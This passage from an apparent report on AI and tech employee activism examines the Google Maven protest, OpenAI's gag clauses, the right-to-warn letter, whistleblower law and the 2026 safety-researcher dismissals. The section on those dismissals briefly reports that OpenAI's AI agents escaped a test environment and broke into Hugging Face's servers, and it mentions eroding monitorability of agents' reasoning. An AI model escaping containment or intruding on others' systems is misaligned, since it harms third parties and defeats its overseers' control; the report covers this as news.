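A company can respond to a protest with a statement, a decision or a lasting rule, and these deserve different amounts of credit. A *statement* is anything the company says about its values or intentions. It is easy to make, and staff can check only that the company said it. A *decision* is a specific thing the company does or stops doing, which staff can check against a contract or a product. A *lasting rule* also covers cases that have not come up yet, and it continues to constrain the company when following it would hurt the business. Staff can tell whether a company has adopted such a rule only over time, once the company has faced that situation.

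Google clearly made a statement, part of it before giving up Maven. In the last week of May, it told The New York Times that principles under development would rule out using AI in weaponry. Pichai called the finished principles "concrete standards" in a passage that Digital Trends quoted. But CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that he did not specify how anyone would hold Google to them.

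Google decided to let the contract expire, which was less than the signers wanted. They had asked for immediate cancellation, but Google worked on Maven for another nine months. Google also claimed that it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could keep using without its help. The academics replied that Google was also contributing engineering expertise. If they were right, the Pentagon lost mainly the help of Google's engineers.

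Employees wanted a ban on "warfare technology", but Google's principles banned only weapons and a few related uses. Google said Maven was neither a weapon nor an offensive tool, because it just flagged images for human review. By that account, the principles would have allowed Google to renew the contract that had led employees to demand them, unless someone could show that the drone surveillance violated international norms.

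A staff email described by BNN Bloomberg (2018) went further, reporting Greene as saying that Google would not pursue "similar" Pentagon contracts. Google then had to decide which contracts counted as similar. Greene also told GeekWire that the ban on weapon systems was "unambiguous". It probably was, but the difficult cases were things that help a military fight but aren't weapons.

In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. This is the best evidence that its 2018 commitments constrained it. It isn't conclusive, because Bloomberg had described Google's chances of winning Pentagon cloud work as already slim before the Maven dispute damaged them further.

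### Did the staff cause it?

It is unclear whether Google would have renewed the Project Maven contract without the employee protest, but its sales team hoped to. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black of the defence sales team, who wrote in September 2017 that the deal was worth a total of $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She linked Maven directly to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing and called the faster security certification that came with the project "priceless".

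In mid-May, executives were still defending the contract, and Gizmodo judged that the protest had done little to sway them. About two weeks later, they decided not to renew it. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that the company hoped to head off a rebellion by employees. *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (Android Authority, 2018) reported that Greene told staff the backlash had been bad for the company. Greene ran the business that lost the contract, so her remark is useful evidence, but "backlash" could refer to press coverage as much as to the employee petition.

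Executives were worried about press coverage before any employee objected. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues in the September emails that the project would be "red meat to the media", and Google's terms with ECS Federal prevented press releases without Google's consent. The timing is also consistent with press coverage having influenced the company. The New York Times ran a long article on the dispute in the last days of May, and The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May. Greene made her announcement the next morning, eight weeks after the letter became public.

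But employees were producing a good part of the press coverage themselves. People who resigned gave interviews, internal documents kept reaching reporters, and the revolt itself was much of the story. In the inequality from the invented lab, such coverage belongs to R, the outside harm from refusing.

Another explanation is that the contract was too small to fight over. Greene told staff it was worth "only" $9 million, and Reuters' source put it under $10 million, both well short of Black's $15 million. Black also wrote that spending would reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to mean Google's revenue, but her sentence could equally describe the whole programme's budget. In that case, if Google had kept the same share as in the first deal, half to three-fifths, it would have received $125 million to $150 million a year.

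Either way, Google's immediate loss was small, but its possible future loss was large. Fortune (2018) noted that an unnamed defence official had called Maven a "pathfinder" for further work. The contract's low value helps explain why Google could give way, but not why it would abandon a contract it had competed for five months to win.

Some senior people also had doubts. *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (pbokelly, 2018), a blog post, quotes a New York Times report that executives at DeepMind, a London laboratory Google had bought in 2014, said they were completely opposed to military and surveillance work. The terms of the purchase barred such uses of DeepMind's technology. Geoffrey Hinton, an eminent AI researcher, was open about his reluctance to work for the US government.

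These doubts had not stopped Google from signing the contract in September 2017, so they cannot alone explain the June 2018 decision. They may well have shaped the principles, since Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company's leading AI researchers had helped to guide them. Hinton was also an employee, and very hard to replace. If his reluctance moved Pichai, then staff pressure worked, but through one person's standing, which counting signatures could not have measured.

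Academics can also claim some credit for Google's principles. *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing* (Casilli, 2018) described them as following "our joint action". Casilli was among the first signers of the academic letter, so he had a reason to think it mattered. The letter came late, and Google had been promising a policy on machine learning since March. Academics can win something without help from employees. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over fears that it was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not develop such weapons. On the scale used here, that counts as a statement, and it may have described what KAIST already intended.

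Staff pressure was probably necessary for Google's decision on Maven, because the other influences either existed when Google signed the contract or grew out of the protest. It was probably not sufficient, because the contract's low value, wary senior researchers and weeks of bad press also made it easier for management to give in. Greene might have settled the question, but she refused to discuss Maven on the record with GeekWire.

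### What academic studies can add

Belfield's 2020 paper, which counts Maven among the AI community's successes, explains it differently, in terms of veto players, the people or groups whose agreement a change requires. In his analysis, employees, managers and the government all had to agree before American technology companies would work widely on military AI. Managers and the government seem to have thought that only their own agreement was needed.

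The idea explains why a minority can matter, but it fits Maven imperfectly, because only the people doing the work would have a real veto. According to The Intercept's documents, a Pentagon general met 50 members of the Maven team at a Google laboratory in October 2017. Nobody has reported how many of them signed the letter or resigned. The 4,600 signers could not have stopped the project merely by declining to work on it, because nearly all of them worked on something else. They could embarrass the company or leave, and about 13 people did leave.

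Belfield also treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share a political aim and beliefs about their subject. Such groups tend to be persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain and when they reach decision-makers early. Both conditions held in 2018. Belfield expected the advantage to shrink as the terms of debate settled, and this is broadly what happened in arguments over military AI in the following years.

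Belfield's few cases are weak evidence about causes, and he thanks activists and diplomats, but no company managers, for interviews. His most useful comparison, which he mentions only briefly, is with employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, who published their own open letters in June 2018 against work for US immigration agencies. He does not count these as clear successes, though the employees used the same tactic at nearly the same time and many had similarly scarce skills. It is therefore hard to credit the Google letter alone for what the company did.

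He also cites a small survey of UK technology workers in which 16% of those working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. If the figures are roughly right, managers had reason to take talk of resignations seriously. The interviews by Sum and colleagues don't help explain why management acted either, because organisers are poorly placed to know what it would have done without the protests. To find that out, researchers would need records of executives' discussions, or a large set of similar contracts, only some of which drew protests.

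### Dragonfly and the walkout

Google's staff protested twice more that year. In August they learned that Google had been secretly planning Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and wrote a letter against it. Two anonymous employees who circulated the letter complained in an email that staff could not be the only safeguard, and called opposing one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google had recently published principles that might have made such a protest unnecessary. Belfield quotes the email but doesn't report how many people signed the letter or what Google did next, so his account can't show whether the protest changed Google's course.

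The November walkout over sexual harassment helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff, whose contracts had required them to take disputes with the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

| Dispute in 2018 | Visible action | What Google did | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | More than 4,600 signatures; at least 13 resignations | Let the contract lapse; published a ban on AI weapons | Rule, for under seven years |

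| Walkout | About 20,000 people out for a day | Ended forced arbitration for full-time staff | Rule |

The number of participants is a poor predictor of these results. The walkout drew more than four times as many people as the Maven letter, but Google's concession was narrower, though more solid. Belfield's source for the link between the walkout and the arbitration change is an anniversary post by the organisers, titled "When We Organize, We Win", so it needs the same caution as Casilli's account.

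The arbitration change has an advantage over the AI principles because an employee who wants to take Google to court can rely on it, whereas no employee could sue Google for breaking its promise about weapons. The change did not cover contractors, although they had walked out as well.

### Whether it lasted

Project Maven continued after Google's contract ended. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained in March 2019, Google's senior vice-president Kent Walker confirmed that the contract was ending and said that an unnamed technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor. Google's engineers had therefore left the project, but Google's servers remained available for it.

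By July 2019 some employees were complaining again. They told The Intercept (2019) that Google was indirectly helping to deliver advanced AI to the Pentagon and the police by supporting other companies with money and technology.

Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance stayed on its website until February 2025, when the company revised its principles and removed the pledge (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). It had lasted six years and eight months. Last spring Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

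A change that lasted seven years can reasonably count as a change of course, since few corporate policies survive that long as products and competitors change. The contract ran for only 18 months, and Nolan writes that the backlash left Google wary of defence projects in general. It would also be odd to demand more of employees than of anyone else who influences a company, since a shareholder who wins a vote doesn't expect the result to bind the board forever.

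However, the signers asked Google to adopt and enforce a policy that it would not "ever" build warfare technology. They got a pledge that Google could delete when it no longer suited the company, and Google eventually did. Critics can add that the Pentagon never went without the software. On this view, the principles were a long-lived statement, and the protest changed only which company's engineers worked on Maven.

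This report defines a change of course by what the company did and for how long, which favours counting the decision on Maven and giving less weight to the rule. Employees permanently stopped Google from continuing a particular project, but they did not settle its policy, and 2018 is evidence that one protest can't do that.

Part of the reason may be that Google made another protest harder to organise. Belfield had listed mailing lists and internal chat rooms among the tools organisers relied on. Laura Nolan (not the reporter of the same surname), who resigned from Google over Maven, said that the company learned from the episode to crack down on internal communication, and that it shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network. She also said that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees. This is one former employee's view, but it would help explain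 why Google could remove the pledge, because by 2025 the people who had won it had fewer ways to find one another.

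## The cost of speaking publicly: the right-to-warn letter and protection from retaliation

Closing mailing lists, as Laura Nolan said Google did, makes it harder for employees to find one another. A company can also make it expensive for them to speak. On 17 May 2024, Piper revealed that OpenAI had been telling people who left that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, 2024). Within three weeks, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public.

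### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

Staff normally think of vested shares as theirs, like salary they have already been paid. OpenAI's exit papers instead made keeping those shares depend on signing a general release, which gives up legal claims against the company, and a non-disparagement agreement. The non-disparagement agreement lasted for life, and Piper found that even admitting it existed would breach it. OpenAI offered nothing new in return.

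According to leaked documents that Vox published five days later, departing employees had 60 days to sign the release or lose their shares. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer, and OpenAI's representatives resisted requests for another week or two. Most people signed. When one former employee refused and took legal advice, the company instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which holders of private shares can sell them. He would keep his shares but might be unable to sell them for years.

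Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left without signing. He risked nearly $2 million by doing so, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's article. He said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The leaked documents made the first claim harder to believe, because Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity. Those papers contained the 60-day rule. They also allowed OpenAI to reduce the shares of anyone it dismissed to zero, and to decide at its sole discretion who could sell.

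CNBC reported that on 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove those terms from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released most past employees. The release excluded anyone whose agreement was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Mutual terms usually result from negotiated departures, so the exception may have covered some of the most senior people. OpenAI also did not promise to let critics take part in share sales, though a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that the company expected this to continue.

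OpenAI changed course in six days, but the result can't be credited to any meaningful share of its staff. A few people refused to sign or leaked documents, a journalist published them, and the news caused what Vox's sources called a firestorm inside the company. OpenAI said it had never carried out its threat to cancel vested equity, so by conceding it lost only the ability to make that threat. If it had refused, every potential recruit would have learned that much of their pay depended on keeping quiet.

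### The letter of 4 June 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024) was published twelve days after OpenAI's retreat. Its signers accept that AI could bring unprecedented benefits, and they list risks ranging from deeper inequality and manipulation to the loss of control of autonomous systems and human extinction.

The right-to-warn letter argues that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special corporate structures are not enough to overcome them. OpenAI, which a nonprofit board controlled, was the obvious example of such a structure. The companies also know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, yet they have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively,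 employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be failing to address them. Whistleblower law is little help because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The signers asked companies to commit to four things:

1. They would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
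2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

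The fourth commitment is the most demanding for a company, and the signers attached a condition to it. Employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but until then they should remain free to go to the public. But someone has to judge whether a process is adequate and when it has failed, and an alarmed employee and a company lawyer will rarely agree. A company could also fairly object that it can't let each employee decide which secrets the public needs, since its rivals would read them too. The signers' best reply is that a good internal channel would make such leaks unnecessary, so the condition gives companies a reason to build one.

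OpenAI had already granted much of the first request, though only for itself. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer noted that, according to the letter, agreements barred the signers from saying more, which might explain the lack of specific allegations. That may be right, but it makes their case hard to assess, because people with nothing to reveal could give the same explanation.

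### Thirteen names, and how many people behind them

Sorting the signers by status gives a very different picture from the headline number.

| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Only five of the letter's 13 signers worked at an AI company when they signed, and four of them did so anonymously. The fifth was Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic. The four anonymous employees worked at OpenAI, the company at the centre of the dispute over exit agreements. If OpenAI had 1,000 employees, they would have made up 0.4% of its staff.

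All 13 signers acted visibly, even those who withheld their names, but OpenAI's executives could not tell which four of their employees had signed or how many colleagues agreed with them.

There are reasons to think that more did. Many former employees had been free to speak for less than two weeks, and those with mutual agreements were still bound. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. The firings gave anyone at the company who considered signing in May a recent example of the risk.

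Two years after the 2024 right-to-warn letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier. This does not show that another 390 employees had supported the earlier letter but were afraid to sign it. The company had grown, the subject was different, and a petition to the government is safer to sign than a complaint about one's employer. The 2024 letter may have had few signatures because few employees supported it.

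The three outside endorsers partly made up for the missing names. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are among the most eminent researchers in the field, and Stuart Russell co-wrote its standard textbook. None of them worked for the companies concerned, so they could endorse the letter without risking their jobs.

### What companies and lawmakers did next

In *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI told Axios that it welcomed rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. These met part of the letter's second request, but neither was independent of the company. DeepMind had not replied when Axios published. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic went further on the first request. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to use non-disparagement terms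 in ways that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to forbid anyone from disclosing that such a term existed.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures. Complaints like this must be based on an existing law, and securities law does not cover a model that is dangerous but legal.

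California was the first to fill part of that gap. SB 53 became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, which also had whistleblower provisions. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting serious risks to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to act, or to adopt or enforce any rule or contract that prevents such reports. The act took effect at the start of 2026 and requires certain companies to set up anonymous channels (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the law's protections but welcomed the secure channel and a requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace.

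The main weakness of California's SB 53 is its definition of a covered employee. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that the term means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents. This includes safety researchers but may exclude an engineer on another team who discovers the same problem. The danger must also be extreme. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

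Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption protects the employees who make them but also keeps the contents from the public. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports, without names. Until the first summary appears, outsiders have no official count of how many employees have made reports.

Six U.S. senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff. It would protect reports of illegal conduct and of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second protection addresses the signers' complaint that current law protects only reports of crimes. Luskin pointed out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean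 for Tech Workers* that employees would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, only that they raised the matter in good faith.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and no arbitration clause could keep the case out of court.

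More than 20 public interest groups urged Congress in June 2025 to pass the AI whistleblower bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, and House members introduced a companion bill. Senator Chuck Grassley, the lead sponsor of the Senate bill, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

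Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have protected the 13 signers for publishing their letter, because neither covers warnings to the public, which gave the letter its title. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. The federal bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers. These limits may be a reasonable compromise, since officials can review secrets without publishing them. But officials often have no power to act on a danger that breaks no law, and a confidential report would not create the public pressure that moved OpenAI in May 2024.

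### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that the law protected seven machine-shop workers in Baltimore from being fired for walking out together because the shop was bitterly cold. They had no union and had not asked permission.

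The protection depends on what the action is about. In 1953 the US Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes. The technicians were in a pay dispute with the station at the time, but the leaflets didn't mention it, so the court treated them as disloyal attacks on the employer's product. By the same reasoning, an AI company could probably dismiss researchers who strike because its next model could endanger the public, since their complaint, however sincere, is about the product.

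Legal protection therefore depends largely on how employees frame a demand. Asking a company to stop training a model is probably unprotected, whereas asking for written rules on when it may discipline staff for talking to outside experts is plainly about working conditions. The right-to-warn letter contained both sorts of demand. Its objection to companies withholding vested pay was very close to a traditional labour grievance, while its call for public debate about the risks of AI was much further from one. In a 1978 case the Supreme Court accepted that employees may act together on matters beyond their own workplace, such as minimum-wage law, but said that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to qualify. Whether AI safety qualifies will remain uncertain until someone litigates it.

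The act also excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and a senior researcher who directs a team may count as a supervisor. Its usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay, often after years of proceedings, which does little to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The National Labor Relations Act restricts some gag clauses. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering ordinary staff severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. OpenAI was still pressing departing employees to sign its exit agreements more than a year later.

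| | Who it covers | What they may raise | With whom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or contractors | Working conditions, when acting together | Anyone, within limits | In force |
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, people in the company who can act | In force |
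| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Illegal conduct, security lapses, unaddressed public dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Pending |

### Google's firings in 2024

On 16 April 2024, Google employees occupied parts of the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian. They wanted Google to abandon Project Nimbus, an Israeli government contract it shares with Amazon. Police arrested nine protesters that evening. Google fired 28 people the next day and more the following week. The company said it had confirmed that everyone it fired had taken part in the disruption, but the protesters' group said some had been bystanders.

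Fired employees complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Google had retaliated against protected activity. They faced two legal difficulties. They were protesting a contract with a customer, although they could argue that being made to work on it was a condition of their employment. Their use of a sit-in was also a problem, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers may dismiss workers who take over the workplace in a sit-down strike. The petition against Project Maven had raised only the first difficulty, which is one reason a letter is legally safer than a sit-in making the same demand.

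The protest also put little commercial pressure on Google. Alphabet then had about 180,000 employees, so even the protesters' count of about 50 dismissals was less than 0.03% of them, and nothing suggests that Google found the people hard to replace. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* valued the contract at $1.2 billion for the two companies. The contract was still running in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori gave it as one of her reasons for resigning from DeepMind.

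### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who worked on safety and alignment, partly with outside organisations. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August report revealed how large the incident had been.

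At first OpenAI said only that three people had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a fuller statement on 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI did not dismiss people for doing so. They declined to say what the breach was, because they generally keep employment matters private.

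Korbak says managers told him verbally, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believes the real reason for his firing was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. He considers such monitoring one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour. Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the Associated Press (2026), the three said in their joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

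Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the researchers also responded to other rumours in the letter. They said they were not the source of a news article about OpenAI's less monitorable model designs, that board members and top executives knew of their outside contacts, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

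Outsiders can't settle which account is right. The researchers have given specific denials that OpenAI could contradict, and it has chosen not to. But the researchers obviously have a stake in the matter, and an employer may have good legal reasons for silence. Zvi adds that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner in 2024 exactly which action it had fired him for, and that the explanation made the company look worse, so it may have learned to explain less. Both sides may also be describing the same conduct. The three said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", and a company can tolerate informal sharing for months, then start to enforce the written rule.

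OpenAI had put up with open criticism before. Zvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very glad that he was allowed to say so. That supports OpenAI's claim that it does not fire critics. It also means that colleagues had taken Korbak as evidence that speaking was safe, and then saw a security guard walk him out.

US law probably would not have protected their contact with METR, whichever account is true. As safety researchers they were probably covered employees under SB 53, but METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, and the federal bill would not have covered reports to it either. Korbak would have a much better claim if he could show that OpenAI dismissed him for warning his own managers about a catastrophic risk, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence of its motive. In an earlier case, in January 2026, OpenAI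 fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It cited discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026 Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and she criticised the company anyway. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also left DeepMind that month over its military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said the clause made no exception for disclosures that the law protects.

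The DeepMind clause was part of the employment agreement, whereas OpenAI presented its papers to departing employees and threatened their shares. DeepMind staff had therefore accepted the clause when they were thinking about a new job rather than a future dispute. Some British employees discovered it only when they checked their contracts after Liguori's interview.

British law already limited the clause's effect. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure must be in the public interest and tend to show a listed kind of failure, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety, so criticism of a lawful military contract might not qualify. One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause at all, and thought it must therefore be meant to intimidate people. Employees who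 aren't lawyers, and can't ask one without revealing their interest in the answer, may obey the clause even if it is void.

Dozens of staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji that read "1984", according to Washington Post reporting summarised in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Four days later a spokesperson said the clause in new employees' contracts no longer applied after they left. Existing contracts did not change, so current staff had to rely on the executive's word. Steinhorn reported that by 1 December the company was looking to amend existing contracts as well.

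Kirsch had raised the clause in September through a formal protected disclosure, and said that nothing changed. After he and Liguori published it, and colleagues and reporters could see his objection, Google responded in nine days. This suggests that publicity prompted the response, though Google may have been working slowly on his complaint all along, and it also faced public criticism over military contracts at the time.

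### Whether punishment keeps others quiet

Colleagues learn from a firing that speaking is riskier than they thought, which should raise their participation thresholds. The firing can also anger them, or show them how many others are angry, which should lower some thresholds. Both effects can occur at once in the same workforce.

The same dismissal can suppress dissent at one company and set off a revolt at another, depending on how many employees it infuriates. Suppose that after the invented petition ended with one signature because Ben needed to see two names, the company fires a popular colleague. Eighty of the 100 employees become more cautious, and each now needs to see five more names than before. The other 20, scattered evenly through the workforce, are angry enough to sign whatever anyone else does. Their 20 signatures are enough to persuade the least cautious of the other 80, whose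 signatures persuade others, and the petition ends with 84. If the firing had infuriated only three people, the petition would have ended with three signatures, because none of the frightened employees would sign after seeing fewer than five names.

The evidence from real companies is thin, but most of it suggests that employees are afraid to speak publicly. Most people leaving OpenAI before May 2024 signed away their right to criticise it. After the 2026 dismissals, the three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. The researchers are hardly neutral, but they knew those colleagues well. Zvi observed that former OpenAI staff commented freely on the dismissals while current staff said nothing publicly. The DeepMind employees who wanted the right to warn the public would speak to the Washington Post only anonymously, and Liguori said that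 people at DeepMind feared retaliation.

Publicity about gag clauses has, however, brought more people forward. Five days after Piper's first article, Gretchen Krueger, who had recently left OpenAI's policy research team, posted her own criticisms of the company's decision-making and accountability, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported. The right-to-warn letter followed in June. At DeepMind, Liguori's interview prompted dozens of people to discuss a clause that many had never noticed. But these episodes are weak evidence that punishment backfires, because both companies backed down, which made speaking less risky. People may have joined in for that reason, with anger playing little part.

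A dismissal without a stated reason also leaves employees guessing which act was the offence, whereas they can read a public gag clause, ask a lawyer about it and press the company to delete it. Someone who talks to METR every week can't tell whether to send fewer messages, remove more details or stop altogether, and the safest choice is to stop. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could easily do this, and its response will be better evidence of its intentions than its statement that it agrees with the letter.

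Punishment may also change the form of dissent more than the amount. In 2024, Google fired employees who held sit-ins in its offices under their own names. By 2026, its employees in London were opposing military work through a union ballot. Two of them told Steinhorn anonymously that they were partly inspired by a Serbian student movement that deliberately has no leaders, so that nobody can be singled out. The change could mean that employees' thresholds had risen for risky, named acts and stayed low for safe ones, or that employees had found a better method. Anonymous staff surveys before and after a dismissal could help to separate these explanations, but no company is known to have published one, and no existing count includes the people whom a firing has frightened into silence.

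## Asking the government instead of the employer: SB 1047 and Pacing the Frontier

Employees acting together can appeal to the government as well as to their employer. The Project Maven signers addressed Google's chief executive, and the right-to-warn signers addressed the AI companies. But in September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked the governor of California to sign SB 1047, a safety bill. In July 2026, more than a thousand asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development in case that becomes necessary.

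### Why staff go over the employer's head

A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two labs each decide whether to race or go slowly. If both go slowly, each scores 3, because they have time to make their systems safe. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Whatever the other lab does, a lab scores one point more by racing, so both race and score 2 instead of 3. Employees who persuaded one lab to slow down would lower its score from 2 to 1.

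Now suppose a government imposes a two-point fine on any lab that races. Racing then scores 2 against a slow rival and 0 against a racing one, while going slowly still scores 3 and 1. Both labs slow down, and both do better than before the fine. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on executives agreeing that a shared slowdown is better than a shared race. An executive who thinks the risks are exaggerated would score the outcomes differently and oppose the rule.

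Asking the government instead of the employer reduces C, what the company loses by giving way, in the inequality from the invented lab. A company that slows down alone could lose its place in the industry, but it loses much less by supporting a rule that also binds its rivals. A government can also check compliance. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to experts, no company can credibly slow down on its own, and the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that would verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Competition law is another reason to involve the government, because rivals that privately agree to develop products more slowly may be breaking it.

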